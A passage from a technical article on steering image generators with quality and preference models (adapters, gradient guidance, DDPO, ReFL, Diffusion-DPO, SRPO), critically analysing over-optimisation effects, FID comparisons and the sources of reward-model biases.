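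The percentages are hard to interpret because they depend on where a scale starts. A rise from 4.0 to 4.4 on a scale from 1 to 5 is a gain of 10%. If the same scale ran from 0 to 4, the rise would be from 3.0 to 3.4, a gain of 13%.

Agreement among 21 quality models is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because nine of them learned from KonIQ-10k alone and may share its quirks. Models trained on different datasets can also make the same mistakes. When Abud and colleagues raised both λ and δ to 1, the adapter sometimes made what they call "over-stylized" images, which most quality models rated highly although they usually looked no better. A developer who checked such images with a second or third quality model might therefore not notice the problem.

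Human judgements are more convincing. Abud and colleagues showed 1,017 people pairs of pictures made from the same prompt and seed, and at least ten people judged each pair. The adapter in this study used both TOPIQ and the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor. With the adapter set to high quality, most voters preferred its picture in 60% of pairs and the unsteered SDXL picture in 32%, while about 7% were ties. With 300 prompts, the standard error of the 60% is just under 3 points, so chance can't explain the result.

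The instructions may explain some of it. Abud and colleagues told participants to consider overall aesthetic appeal and "clarity, contrast, brightness, color saturation, and so on". Clarity and saturation are close to the features that TOPIQ and LAION's predictor tend to increase, so someone who would normally have preferred the softer picture might have chosen the sharper one because the instructions mentioned clarity. The instructions also told participants to look for defects such as extra fingers. Participants never saw the prompt, so they couldn't tell if steering had made a scene that was meant to be gloomy too colourful.

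A simple control would be to sharpen unsteered SDXL pictures and strengthen their colours in a photo editor. If these pictures won about as often as the adapter's, the adapter would have learned little beyond those two adjustments.

The expanded version of the paper adds a second study, in which more than 850 people compared nine methods on 50 prompts. Gradient guidance came last, below SDXL with no steering. This is a clear case of over-optimisation, although the study tested gradient guidance with only one quality model, TReS. The adapter beat most of the other methods but lost slightly to Diffusion-DPO, which trains the generator itself on people's choices. Combining the adapter with Diffusion-DPO worked better than using either alone.

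### The look each quality model produces

At high settings, an adapter trained on TOPIQ made pictures sharper, and one trained on LAION's predictor made colours stronger. An adapter trained on both showed both effects. Abud and colleagues base these descriptions on example pictures and didn't measure sharpness or saturation across a large sample, so the size of the effects is unknown.

The fixed prompt and seed also affect which preferences show in the images. The Metropolitan Museum and WikiArt audits suggest that LAION's predictor scores recognisable scenes and people higher than objects and abstract art. An adapter can't easily act on that preference if the prompt asks for a vase, but it can make the vase more colourful. Abud and colleagues found that technical scores rose more easily than aesthetic ones, and suggest this is because aesthetic scores depend more on composition. The saturated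 colours may therefore reflect only a small part of the predictor's preferences, the part that is easiest to act on.

The adapter trained on LAION's predictor alone also worked poorly. The requested score had no significant correlation with the predictor's score for the resulting image. Abud and colleagues suspect that the final 3,000 training steps caused this. That is plausible, because every image in those steps had a LAION score above 6.5. The adapter was therefore trained on no low scores and little variation among high ones during those steps, while TOPIQ's scores for the same images could still vary. Some of this adapter's look may come from the 170,000 images rather than from the score. But all the adapters trained on those images, so the images alone can't explain why this one produced stronger colours than TOPIQ's did.

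Strong gradient guidance left marks that were much less like anything a rater would ask for. The grids appeared with TReS and HyperIQA. With TOPIQ and DBCNN, the changes were concentrated in small areas, and in one TOPIQ example Abud and colleagues describe new objects that drew the quality model's attention and raised the score. Guidance with NIMA or HyperIQA could also crowd pictures with fine detail and variations in colour.

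HyperIQA and DBCNN were both trained on KonIQ-10k, with the same raters, yet they produced different patterns, so the difference must come from the networks or how they were trained. With the adapter, HyperIQA's scores led to sharper, more detailed pictures without grids. A grid therefore shows where the network makes mistakes on pictures that don't occur in its training data, and is a poor guide to what HyperIQA's raters liked.

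When given a low-quality target, at the 1st percentile of HyperIQA's scores, the adapter imitated JPEG compression. This fault must be common enough among low-scoring training images for the adapter to learn it. Abud and colleagues warn that setting a high target score won't reliably remove faults that quality models often miss, such as distorted limbs.

A single score doesn't show which fault lowered it, since blur and compression can both produce a 2 out of 5. In a variant of the method, Abud and colleagues replaced the score with the internal activations of ARNIQA, a technical quality model whose network learned to distinguish types of damage. They took damaged pictures from KADID-10k and used SDXL to try to reproduce the same damage in new pictures. The rank correlation between the ARNIQA scores of the originals and those of the new pictures was 0.80 with the activations and 0.53 with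 the score alone. Because ARNIQA both guided the generation and scored the results, these figures may overstate how well the method works, but they suggest that a quality model can contain much more detailed information about an image than its score does.

### One architecture, several datasets

TOPIQ and LAION's predictor differ in both their networks and the ratings they were trained on, so comparing them can't show which causes the difference in how the images look. Abud and colleagues also trained adapters with several versions of the same quality model, such as TOPIQ trained on KonIQ-10k, SPAQ, FLIVE or AVA. These versions allow a better comparison because the network stays the same.

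They compared the results using the Fréchet inception distance (FID). A network called Inception turns each picture into a list of numbers, and FID compares the averages and spreads of those numbers in two sets of pictures:

FID = |μ₁ − μ₂|² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Here μ is the average list and Σ describes how the numbers vary together. If each picture had only one number, with standard deviation σ, FID would be (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)². Two sets with the same average but standard deviations of 2 and 1 would have an FID of 1, so a generator's FID against a set of photographs can rise just because its pictures become less varied.

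The generated pictures came from 10,000 captions in COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. The table gives their FID to all of COCO's training photographs and to the 10% with the best quality scores. A lower FID means the generated pictures are closer to the photographs.

| Quality model | Ratings it learned from | FID to all of COCO | FID to the top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOPIQ | KonIQ-10k | 20.17 | 26.90 |
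| TOPIQ | SPAQ | 20.28 | 27.79 |
| TOPIQ | FLIVE | 21.04 | 26.28 |
| TOPIQ | AVA | 22.25 | 30.40 |
| MUSIQ | KonIQ-10k | 20.77 | 27.08 |
| MUSIQ | AVA | 21.20 | 30.08 |
| ARNIQA | KonIQ-10k | 21.13 | 27.53 |
| ARNIQA | FLIVE | 20.44 | 26.58 |
| ARNIQA | KADID-10k | 20.35 | 27.56 |
| MANIQA | KonIQ-10k | 21.74 | 28.57 |
| MANIQA | PIPAL | 19.27 | 27.19 |
| None (unsteered SDXL) | – | 19.92 | 28.41 |

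In the last column, the ratings seem to matter much more than the architecture. Replacing KonIQ-10k with AVA raises the FID by 3.50 for TOPIQ and 3.00 for MUSIQ. Replacing TOPIQ with MUSIQ changes the FID by only 0.18 for models trained on KonIQ-10k and 0.32 for those trained on AVA. Compared with no steering, the versions trained on technical ratings mostly bring SDXL's images closer to the top photographs, while the AVA versions move them further away.

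The rest of Abud and colleagues' results support a distinction between technical and aesthetic ratings, but not a finer one. Nine architectures trained on KonIQ-10k have FIDs from 26.55 to 28.57, and all three trained on AVA, including NIMA at 30.55, lie well outside that range. But TOPIQ's results for KonIQ-10k, SPAQ and FLIVE differ by at most 1.51, less than the spread among the nine architectures. FLIVE has a lower FID than KonIQ-10k for both TOPIQ and ARNIQA, which may be a real effect. The paper gives one result per quality model, without repeated training runs, so it is unknown how much these figures would vary by chance.

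A more serious problem is that Abud and colleagues selected the top 10% of photographs by their average score across the same family of quality models they were testing. Of the 21 models, 17 were trained on technical ratings and four on aesthetic ones. The selected photographs will mostly be those that technical models favour, which gives an adapter trained on technical scores an advantage. If 17 of the 21 had been trained on AVA instead, the AVA versions might have come out closest.

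The FID to all of COCO avoids this problem because the photographs weren't selected with a quality model. The AVA versions are still further from COCO than the KonIQ-10k versions, but the gap shrinks from 3.50 to 2.08 for TOPIQ and from 3.00 to 0.43 for MUSIQ. The two architectures now differ by 0.60 on KonIQ-10k and 1.05 on AVA, so for MUSIQ the choice of ratings no longer matters more than the choice of architecture. There is fairly good evidence that different ratings push SDXL in different directions, but most of the separation in the last column depends on how the researchers chose the photographs.

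A higher FID also doesn't mean worse pictures. Pictures that resemble AVA's contest entries should look less like everyday photographs. In the human study of nine methods, people slightly preferred Diffusion-DPO to the adapter trained on TOPIQ and LAION's predictor, although Diffusion-DPO had a higher FID to the top 10% (38.88 versus 28.44).

The adapters' final training steps used LAION's top-scoring images, and unsteered SDXL didn't have this training, which affects every comparison with it. An adapter might improve SDXL's pictures partly because it was trained on 170,000 attractive images, whatever score the user requests. The human study partly rules this out, since the same adapter won more often when set to high quality than to medium quality, and only the requested score differed. Comparisons between adapters are more reliable because all had the same extra training, though this may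 have made their results more alike. Training another adapter on the same images with randomly shuffled scores would show how much of the change comes from the images alone.

KonIQ-10k and AVA differ in their images, their raters and the questions those raters answered, so even a clean comparison of TOPIQ's versions by FID couldn't show which of these differences matters most.

Steering can also change what a picture contains. On GenEval, a test in which an object detector checks whether pictures match their prompts, SDXL drew the right number of objects 43.75% of the time. Steering with TOPIQ's KonIQ-10k version reduced this to 38.75%, while steering with its FLIVE version raised it to 45.94%. Abud and colleagues suspect that some adapters add small details that the detector counts as extra objects. Judging by the published percentages, this part of the test appears to use only 320 pictures,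 so each figure has a standard error of almost 3 points and the difference between the two versions could be due to chance.

### Searching the starting noise for a higher score

In *When No-Reference Image Quality Models Meet MAP Estimation in Diffusion Latents*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) obtained much better results from gradient guidance than Abud and colleagues did, by changing what the search can alter. They started from photographs with real faults, improved each one by raising its score from a quality model, and had people judge the improved versions. They compared eight quality models, all technical.

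They describe the task as maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimation, which means finding the most probable clean image x given the faulty photograph x₀. By Bayes' rule, that probability is proportional to the product of two terms. One measures how well x agrees with x₀, and the other how plausible x is as an image in its own right. The researchers set the first to exp(−D(x, x₀)), where D is a distance, and the second to exp(β · q(x)), where q is the quality score. Maximising the product is the same as minimising

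D(x, x₀) − β · q(x)

Minimising this objective by changing pixels directly didn't work. With LIQE, one of the best technical models, small values of β raised the score without visibly improving the image, and larger ones produced obvious artefacts. A quality model's score is evidently a poor measure of plausibility when the search can produce any arrangement of pixels.

The researchers therefore searched over the starting noise of a diffusion model instead. If h(z) is the picture that the generator makes from noise z, the task is to find the z that minimises

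D(h(z), x₀) − β · q(h(z))

In each of up to 40 rounds, the generator produces a complete picture in 20 steps, the quality model scores it, and the program traces the gradient back to the noise. Every candidate is a picture the generator can make. Abud and colleagues' method, by contrast, scored half-finished pictures and altered them during generation.

The search has to begin with noise that reproduces the faulty photograph, and ordinary diffusion sampling can't be reversed exactly. Zhang and colleagues used a method called EDICT, which keeps two copies of the latent, x and y, and updates each with the help of the other:

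new x = a · x + b · ε(y)

new y = a · y + b · ε(new x)

Given both new values, one can compute ε(new x) and solve the second equation for the old y, then compute ε(old y) and solve the first equation for the old x. The full method also mixes the two copies slightly at each step to keep the calculation stable.

For D, the researchers shrank both 512 × 512 pictures to 16 × 16 before comparing them. These small versions preserve the layout and main colours but not the texture, so the search can replace blurred fur with sharp fur but has much less freedom to strengthen the colours overall. When the researchers left out D and maximised LIQE's score alone, the colours drifted away from the original's. The experiment therefore mainly compares how quality models change detail, and it couldn't have revealed a preference for saturation like the one Abud and colleagues saw with LAION's predictor.

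The generator was Stable Diffusion 2.0 with ControlNet, an add-on that also gives it the faulty photograph as a guide. For each of the 28 pairs of quality models, the researchers chose 20 photographs, favouring those where the two results differed most. Twenty-five people picked the better result in all 560 comparisons. In the scores below, a gap of 1 means people would choose the higher-scoring model's result 75% of the time. The last column gives each model's ordinary SRCC with human ratings on SPAQ, which none of them had trained on.

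| Quality model | Ratings it learned from | Score from people's choices | SRCC on SPAQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIQE | Six datasets | 1.220 | 0.881 |
| MUSIQ | KonIQ-10k | 1.088 | 0.853 |
| UNIQUE | Six datasets | 0.870 | 0.838 |
| HyperIQA | KonIQ-10k | 0.433 | 0.776 |
| DBCNN | KonIQ-10k | 0.294 | 0.789 |
| CLIP-IQA+ | KonIQ-10k | −0.812 | 0.855 |
| PaQ-2-PiQ | FLIVE | −0.886 | 0.827 |
| NIQE | None | −2.218 | 0.706 |

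LIQE comes first and NIQE last on both measures, but the order in between changes. CLIP-IQA+ has the second-highest SRCC but only the sixth-best results. The rank correlation between the two measures is about 0.62, which with eight models isn't enough to rule out chance. This fits the earlier finding that a similarity measure's agreement with ratings is a poor predictor of how well it works as a training objective. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some quality models rely on shortcuts specific to their datasets, which SRCC doesn't reveal but which show up when a program optimises the score.

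The four models trained only on KonIQ-10k learned from the same ratings, but their scores range from 1.088 to −0.812. A gap of 1.9 means people would choose MUSIQ's result over CLIP-IQA+'s about 90% of the time. In Abud and colleagues' adapter experiments, these two models had similar FIDs to the top 10% of COCO, at 27.08 and 26.55.

The most likely reason is that the adapter used only the models' scores for existing images, and models trained on the same ratings tend to give those images similar scores. A gradient depends on how the score responds to tiny changes in an image, which the ratings hardly constrain. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different generators and tests. But it suggests that the ratings can matter more than the network when steering uses conditioning, and that the network can matter a great deal when it uses gradients.

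CLIP-IQA+ ranked low because it changed the photographs very little. Its developers kept CLIP's weights fixed and adjusted only the text prompts it compares with an image, which Zhang and colleagues think limited what it could learn about quality. Making small changes is a disadvantage when a photograph is bad, but when it is good, people would probably prefer CLIP-IQA+'s result to NIQE's, which added visible distortions. The ranking therefore applies to improving faulty photographs with this method, as the researchers acknowledge.

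Like Abud and colleagues, they found that each quality model changes pictures in its own way. In one photograph, LIQE restored natural-looking fur on an animal's tail, while MUSIQ added thick, unnatural hairs along its edge. MUSIQ did better than LIQE on a picture of postage stamps, though. UNIQUE sometimes removed blur so aggressively that the result looked unnatural.

The table includes no architecture trained on two different sets of ratings, so the ranking can't isolate the effect of the data as the TOPIQ comparison does. But a follow-up experiment comes close to isolating the effect of the network. Zhang and colleagues trained a new version of LIQE on the same six datasets as the original. The new version processes each picture at three sizes, an idea from MUSIQ, and its training omits two side tasks. On 20 photographs chosen to bring out the differences, its results won 76.4% of the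 votes against the original's.

In one of these photographs, LIQE's result merged the middle distance with the background, while the new version's result kept them apart. This difference resembles the disagreement over blurred backgrounds between photographers and the crowd workers who rated KonIQ-10k, one of the six datasets. But both models learned from the crowd workers' ratings, so those ratings alone don't explain the lost depth in LIQE's result.

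## Training image generators on models of human preference

Adapters and gradient guidance don't change a generator's weights, so a user can switch them off. Developers can also change the weights so that the generator makes higher-scoring pictures by default. This training usually uses a preference model as the reward model. Three open ones from 2023, ImageReward, PickScore and HPS v2, became common choices.

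### The choices behind the preference models

*ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used annotators hired through a data-labelling company, who rated each picture on several points and then ranked the four to nine pictures made for each prompt. *Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) used a web app where volunteers typed their own prompts and chose between two pictures. The app then replaced the rejected picture and asked them to choose again. The PickScore model was trained on these choices. *Human Preference Score v2* (HPS v2; Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023) used contract workers, who ranked four pictures per prompt.

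All three learned from images made by generators that are now old. In *HPSv3*, Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) built a successor to HPS v2 with images from newer generators, more raters per pair and a larger network. The 2026 preference model with around 5 million votes, described earlier, goes further. But researchers still use the older data. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) learns individual tastes from the choices of Pick-a-Pic's 631 most active users.

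| Model | Who chose | Source of the images | Prompts | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | Annotators from a labelling company | Stable Diffusion | 8,878 from Stable Diffusion users | Allowed, but left out of training |
| PickScore | 4,375 volunteers | Stable Diffusion 2.1, Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0, early SDXL | 37,523 by the volunteers | Half a win for each image |
| HPS v2 | 50 contract workers and 7 checkers | CogView2, DALL·E 2, Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0, photographs | Users' prompts rewritten by ChatGPT, photo captions | None in the labels |
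| HPSv3 | 9–19 annotators per pair, plus Midjourney users | 16 generators, photographs | Users' prompts, captions of photographs | Pairs with low agreement left out |

The instructions to raters also differed. Pick-a-Pic's volunteers chose the picture they preferred. ImageReward's annotators were told that realism and harmlessness usually matter more than matching the prompt. HPS v2's workers were told to rank a more attractive, undistorted picture first even if another matched the prompt better, and to rely on the prompt mainly when the pictures looked about equally good. A generator trained on HPS v2 could therefore score higher by making a beautiful picture that departs slightly from the prompt.

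Wu and colleagues also had ChatGPT remove style words from the prompts, because 28.5% of the prompts in their source mentioned "artstation", an art-sharing site. This made the prompts clearer and fairer to generators that weren't trained on the word. But they also told ChatGPT to remove words about light and sharpness, so the raters often saw prompts that didn't specify the lighting. Their choices reflect the lighting people like by default, and a reward model trained on those choices may apply that default even when a prompt asks for a dim room.

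Pick-a-Pic has a different confound, the guidance scale, which sets how strongly the prompt influences each sampling step. The app varied this setting, and users usually preferred pictures made at a scale of 9 to those made at 3. A higher scale generally strengthens colour and contrast as well as the match to the prompt, so the choices alone can't show which of these effects users wanted.

Some prompts also appear very often in Pick-a-Pic. Wu and colleagues found that 4.7% of its prompts supply 34.9% of its examples. Kirstain and colleagues weighted each example by the inverse of its prompt's frequency, so those prompts carry only about 4.7% of the total weight.

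To test how much the data matters, Ma and colleagues trained the HPSv3 network separately on three older datasets: Pick-a-Pic, ImageReward and HPS v2. The version trained on Pick-a-Pic predicted 70.6% of held-out Pick-a-Pic choices, compared with 64.4% for each of the other two. On the ImageReward and HPS v2 test sets, the version trained on the matching dataset also did best, by about 2 to 5 percentage points. The network was the same each time, so the preferences it learned depended on who made the choices and which images they chose between.

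### Two ways to train on a score

DDPO, which Black and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses reinforcement learning. Making high-scoring pictures more likely requires knowing how a change in the weights affects a picture's probability, which is hard to calculate for a diffusion model. DDPO gets around the problem by treating each denoising step as a separate decision. A step draws the next latent from a normal distribution whose centre the network predicts, so the probability of each step is easy to compute:

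change in weights ∝ A · Σ ∇ log p(next latent | current latent, prompt)

The sum runs over all steps, and A is the picture's score minus the average score for that prompt. If four pictures score 5, 6, 6 and 7, training makes the steps that led to the 7 more likely and the steps that led to the 5 less likely. The method needs only a number from the reward model, so people's ratings could in principle replace it. The drawback of this method is that one number per picture gives little information about what to change, and training needs many pictures.

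Backpropagation through the reward uses more information: the score's gradient, which the program traces back through the generator to its weights. ReFL, the method of Xu and colleagues, runs at least 30 of 40 denoising steps normally. It then has the network predict the finished picture in a single step:

predicted image = (x − σ · ε) / α

Here x is the noisy latent, ε is the predicted noise, and α and σ are the proportions of image and noise at that step. ReFL waits so long because ImageReward gave the predicted pictures uniformly low scores during the first 15 steps, and its scores became reliable only after about 30 steps. Another method, DRaFT, traces the gradient through the last few sampling steps themselves.

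*Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2025) points out a side effect of training only on the later steps. The early steps settle a picture's layout and the later ones refine its texture and colour, so the reward model can change a picture's finish much more easily than its composition. Even if raters cared mostly about composition, the generator might raise its score mostly through colour and texture.

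### How training turns a mild preference into a strong one

Training on a score commonly includes a penalty for moving away from the original generator, as *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes. If p₀(x) is the original probability of picture x, p(x) its new probability and r(x) its score, training aims to maximise

average of [r(x) − β · ln(p(x)/p₀(x))]

with the average taken over the new generator's pictures. The average of the logarithm is called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and β sets how much it counts.

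At the best p, moving a little probability from one picture to another can't improve the result. This is true only if the expression in square brackets has the same value, c, for every picture. Solving for p gives

p*(x) = p₀(x) · exp((r(x) − c)/β), or p*(x) ∝ p₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β)

Suppose the original generator makes saturated and muted pictures equally often, and 60% of raters choose the saturated one. The Bradley–Terry gap between them is ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.405. The trained generator makes saturated pictures exp(0.405/β) = 1.5^(1/β) times as often as muted ones.

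| β | Saturated pictures per muted picture | Share saturated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 69% |
| 0.2 | 7.6 | 88% |
| 0.1 | 58 | 98% |

The reward model here has learned the raters' preference exactly, and at β = 1 the generator reproduces their 60–40 split. At β = 0.1, it produces muted pictures only 2% of the time, although 40% of raters prefer them. The optimisation causes this near-uniform look, which no group of raters asked for. Values of β aren't comparable between projects, because doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. In practice, training usually stops before the generator reaches p*, which has a similar effect to using a larger β.

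The usual human test wouldn't reveal the loss of variety. Suppose raters compare one picture from the original generator with one from the trained generator, and split evenly when both are saturated or both muted. The generator with 60% saturated pictures wins 51% of the time, and the one with 98% wins 55%, so a developer would see the loss as an improvement. Showing raters ten pictures from each generator would be a better check.

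How ties are handled also affects the outcome. If 30 of 100 raters prefer saturated pictures, 20 prefer muted ones and 50 have no preference, the three labelling rules below would produce very different generators.

| Labelling rule | Share of wins for saturated | Bradley–Terry gap | Saturated pictures at β = 1 | At β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tie is half a win for each | 55% | 0.20 | 55% | 88% |
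| Ties are left out | 60% | 0.405 | 60% | 98% |
| Nine raters must choose, and only unanimous pairs count | 86% | 1.81 | 86% | Over 99.9% |

In the last row, raters with no preference choose at random, so each rater picks the saturated picture with probability 0.55. The probability that all nine pick it is 0.55⁹, about six times the probability that all nine pick the muted one, 0.45⁹.

The first rule is PickScore's and the second is ImageReward's. The third is an extreme version of HPSv3's, since Ma and colleagues trained on pairs with a confidence score of at least 0.95, which didn't always require unanimity. Real pairs also differ in more than saturation. Removing disputed pairs is a sensible way to remove careless answers, but it also removes evidence that a preference was mild.

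### Training on the choices directly

Diffusion-DPO, developed by Wallace and colleagues, needs no reward model. It starts from the formula for p* and solves it for the score:

r(x) = β · ln(p*(x)/p₀(x)) + c

For two pictures made from the same prompt, c cancels, and the Bradley–Terry formula becomes

P(a beats b) = σ(β · ln(p(a)/p₀(a)) − β · ln(p(b)/p₀(b)))

Diffusion-DPO adjusts the generator itself until a formula based on the probabilities it assigns to pictures predicts the raters' choices. Those probabilities are hard to compute, so the method uses the generator's error in removing noise from each picture instead. A low error means the generator would be likely to make a picture like that. *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (2024) calls Diffusion-DPO a simple and effective baseline and notes that Stable Diffusion 3 builds on it.

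A generator trained this way can't exploit a reward model's mistakes, but it can still amplify a preference. If saturated pictures win 60% of the training pairs, the ideal result is still p*. The confounds in the choices also remain.

Diffusion-DPO has a loophole of its own. Let E be the current generator's error and E₀ the original's. The loss that Baidu's team used for ERNIE-Image, in the *ERNIE-Image Technical Report*, amounts to

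−ln σ(β · [(E − E₀ for the rejected picture) − (E − E₀ for the chosen picture)])

Suppose β is 0.05, as in Baidu's work, and all the errors start at 100, so the loss is 0.69. If the error rises to 150 for the rejected picture and 110 for the chosen one, the loss falls to 0.13, even though the generator has become worse at making both. Baidu's team reports that this can ruin the generator. To penalize growing errors, they added 0.35 times the error on the chosen picture and 0.15 times the error on the rejected one to the loss. They also stopped after a few DPO steps, which they found sufficient when the original generator and the reward model were both strong.

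### What happens to the pictures

The clearest measurements of over-optimisation come from Shen and colleagues. They trained FLUX.1-dev, an open generator from 2024, with several methods, each using a version of HPS v2 as the reward model. Ten trained annotators and three experts then took part in rating pictures for 500 prompts on a four-step scale. The table gives the share of ratings that were "excellent", the top step. GenEval tests whether the pictures contain what the prompt asked for.

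| Training | HPS v2.1 score | ImageReward score | GenEval | Realism excellent | Overall excellent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.289 | 1.115 | 0.678 | 8.2% | 5.3% |
| ReFL | 0.298 | 1.195 | 0.656 | 5.5% | 3.1% |
| DRaFT | 0.296 | 1.178 | 0.636 | 8.3% | 4.7% |
| DanceGRPO | 0.297 | 1.218 | 0.585 | 5.3% | 3.7% |

DanceGRPO is a newer reinforcement learning method. All three methods raised the score they trained on, but people gave fewer top ratings overall. With 500 prompts, a figure near 5% has a standard error of about 1 percentage point, so any single drop could be partly due to chance, but none of the methods improved the overall result. ImageReward and PickScore, which weren't used in training, also scored the pictures higher, so they didn't reveal the problem either.

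GenEval scores fell too, most for DanceGRPO. HPS v2's rating guidelines prioritize appearance over fidelity to the prompt, which would produce such a drop. General damage to the generator could also cause it. Training on choices from raters given the opposite instruction would help distinguish the two causes.

ReFL had done well in its original test, in which Xu and colleagues used it to train Stable Diffusion 1.4 with ImageReward as the reward model. People preferred the trained generator's pictures to the original's 58.8% of the time. FLUX.1-dev is a much stronger generator, and a reward model trained on older pictures may not have been able to improve it much. But the two tests also used different reward models and raters, and Shen and colleagues wrote their own version of ReFL, so the comparison is rough.

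How the images drift depends on the reward model. Shen and colleagues say that HPS v2 favours reddish tones, PickScore favours purple pictures and ImageReward favours overexposed areas. They list these as known biases and don't give colour or brightness measurements. In their example pictures, DanceGRPO's results were too glossy and had bright outlines around objects. They also cite earlier findings that common reward models prefer smooth pictures with little detail.

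Ma and colleagues saw strong colours with PickScore even without changing a generator's weights. They had four generators make candidates, used a preference model to select the best, then added noise to the selected picture and had the generator redraw it, over several rounds. When they used PickScore for selection, the final pictures were oversaturated. This suggests that PickScore already gives higher scores to pictures with strong colours, and that repeated selection is enough to produce oversaturation.

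The noise levels at which a generator is trained also affect its faults. Shen and colleagues trained on PickScore during the first quarter of the noise levels, the last quarter or all of them, then asked annotators which picture was worst for being too saturated, too smooth or short of detail. Training on the last quarter produced these faults significantly more often, which is expected if those steps mostly control finish.

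Over-optimisation can also build up over repeated rounds of training. Xu and colleagues tested RAFT, which generates pictures, trains the generator on those that ImageReward scores highest, and repeats the process. The trained generator's win rate against the original was 49.9% after one round, 30.9% after two and 21.0% after three. Some of this decline may come from the generator learning from its own faulty pictures, which would happen with any reward model.

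### Staying close to the original generator

A KL penalty, extra training on ordinary images and early stopping all limit how far the generator can drift, whether the change is good or bad. A large change of style can still incur only a small KL penalty. If half the pictures are muted, removing the muted ones gives a KL divergence of ln 2, or about 0.69. With a penalty weight of β = 0.1, the penalty is 0.07, while the average score rises by 0.20. A penalty strong enough to prevent this would also hold back useful changes, such as fewer malformed hands.

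The penalty requires the program to keep a copy of the original generator and run it during training. Training on extra images avoids this but introduces the preferences used to select them. Xu and colleagues used 625,000 LAION images selected by aesthetic score to keep ReFL stable. Their safeguard against ImageReward's biases therefore pulled the generator towards the kind of images that the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor scores highly.

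### Combining reward models

Developers also combine reward models with opposite faults. Shen and colleagues mention pairing HPS v2.1, which tends towards oversaturation, with CLIP's score, which tends towards underexposure. They argue that this only balances one bias against another, and in their example the result was a compromise between the two looks.

Exact cancellation is also difficult. If one model gives saturated pictures 0.4 extra points and the other takes away 0.3, a gap of 0.1 remains. At β = 0.1, that gap still makes 73% of the pictures saturated. The developer must find suitable weights by trial and error and run every reward model on every training picture. The method works better when the added score measures something the first one misses, such as whether the requested objects are present.

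### Rewarding a difference

Shen and colleagues' own method, SRPO, scores the same picture twice with different words added to the prompt, such as "Realistic photo" and "CG Render" (computer graphics). The reward is the difference. Preference models based on CLIP multiply an image embedding by a text embedding, so this becomes

reward = image · (text with "Realistic photo" − text with "CG Render")

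Suppose a purple tint adds 0.3 to the score with either phrase, while natural skin adds 0.2 with the first and 0.05 with the second. Subtracting the second score from the first leaves 0.15 for the skin and nothing for the tint. The tint cancels only if it adds the same amount with both phrases. If the reward model associates purple with computer graphics, SRPO will push the generator away from purple, even when the prompt asks for it.

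SRPO also trains on the early denoising steps, using a technique called Direct-Align. The program adds known noise to a finished picture and lets the network predict only a small part of it:

recovered image = (x − Δσ · predicted noise − (σ − Δσ) · known noise) / α

Most of the noise is known, so the recovered picture is clear enough to score even when x is 95% noise.

Direct-Align with the ordinary HPS v2.1 score didn't solve the problem. The share of top ratings fell from 8.2% to 5.9% for realism and from 5.3% to 3.9% overall. With the relative reward, those shares rose to 38.9% and 29.4%, so most of the gain seems to come from the subtraction in that reward. Training took 5.3 GPU-hours, compared with 16 for ReFL and 480 for DanceGRPO.

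These gains are very large, but the test favored SRPO, because its phrases steered the generator toward realism and the annotators rated realism and detail. The HPS v2.1 score stayed at 0.289, so the generator improved in the annotators' ratings but not by the standard that HPS v2's raters had set. The developer's choice of phrases did much to determine how the images changed. Someone who wanted illustrations would have to choose other words, and the reward model must have learned them. "Painting", the most common of these words in the HPS v2 training prompts, worked best, while the rarer "Cyberpunk" left grid-like marks in the pictures.

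### Collecting newer ratings

Newer ratings address the cause more directly because they can cover the pictures that current generators make. HPSv3 predicted 76.9% of the choices in its own test set, compared with 65.6% for PickScore and 65.3% for HPS v2. As with ERNIE-Image-Aes, this test set favours the model trained under the same protocol. The repeated-selection experiment provides more persuasive evidence from a separate human comparison, in which people preferred HPSv3's final pictures to ImageReward's 87% of the time.

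The big improvement required both the new choices and a larger network. When Ma and colleagues trained CLIP on the new choices, it reached only 63.5% on the HPSv3 test set, no better than HPS v2, which is CLIP trained on the older choices. The larger HPSv3 network reached only 66.6% when trained on the older choices alone.

HPSv3 is expensive to build and run. Each new pair needed at least nine annotators, while HPS v2 had used one per training prompt. HPSv3 trained on 48 GPUs, while PickScore had trained on eight in under an hour. HPSv3's network also has 7 billion parameters, so scoring every picture a generator makes during training takes more time and computing power.

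## Testing where a model's preference comes from

New ratings like those behind HPSv3 only correct a reward model's preference for saturated pictures if the old ratings caused it. If the preference comes from the model's image encoder, a developer could pay for a million new ratings and still get saturated pictures, so it helps to find the cause before collecting more.

### Six possible sources and their tests

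Suppose a quality model gives saturated pictures higher scores than muted ones, and a generator trained on it makes very colourful images. The table lists six possible sources of this preference and a test for each.

| Possible source | Test | Result that points to this source |
|---|---|---|
| People's taste | Have another group rate the same images | Both groups prefer the saturated images |
| The choice of raters | Have another group rate the same images | Only the original group prefers them |
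| The wording of the question | Ask the same raters another question about the same images | The preference appears with only one of the questions |
| Accidental correlations in the image pool | Change only the saturation in copies of one image, then compare people's ratings with the model's scores | The model scores the saturated copies higher, but people don't |
| The image encoder | Train on the same ratings with another encoder | The preference changes |
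| Errors exploited during optimisation | Show the optimised images to new raters and score them with models that weren't optimised | Only the optimised score rises |

A good first step is to retrain the same architecture on another dataset, as Abud and colleagues did with TOPIQ. If the preference remains, either both datasets contain it or it comes from the network. If it disappears, it came from something in the first dataset, and the tests of the raters, the question they were asked and the images can help narrow down the cause.

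The sources can also add up, in which case the developer needs to know how much each one contributes.

### Splitting a difference between raters and images

Suppose one company has crowd workers rate photographs from contests, and another has photographers rate phone pictures. Each measures its raters' saturation preference as the average rating of the saturated images minus the average rating of the muted ones. The crowd workers' preference is 1.0 point and the photographers' is 0.1. To explain the difference of 0.9, both groups have to rate both pools of images. These are the invented results:

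| | Phone pictures | Contest photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Photographers | 0.1 | 0.3 |
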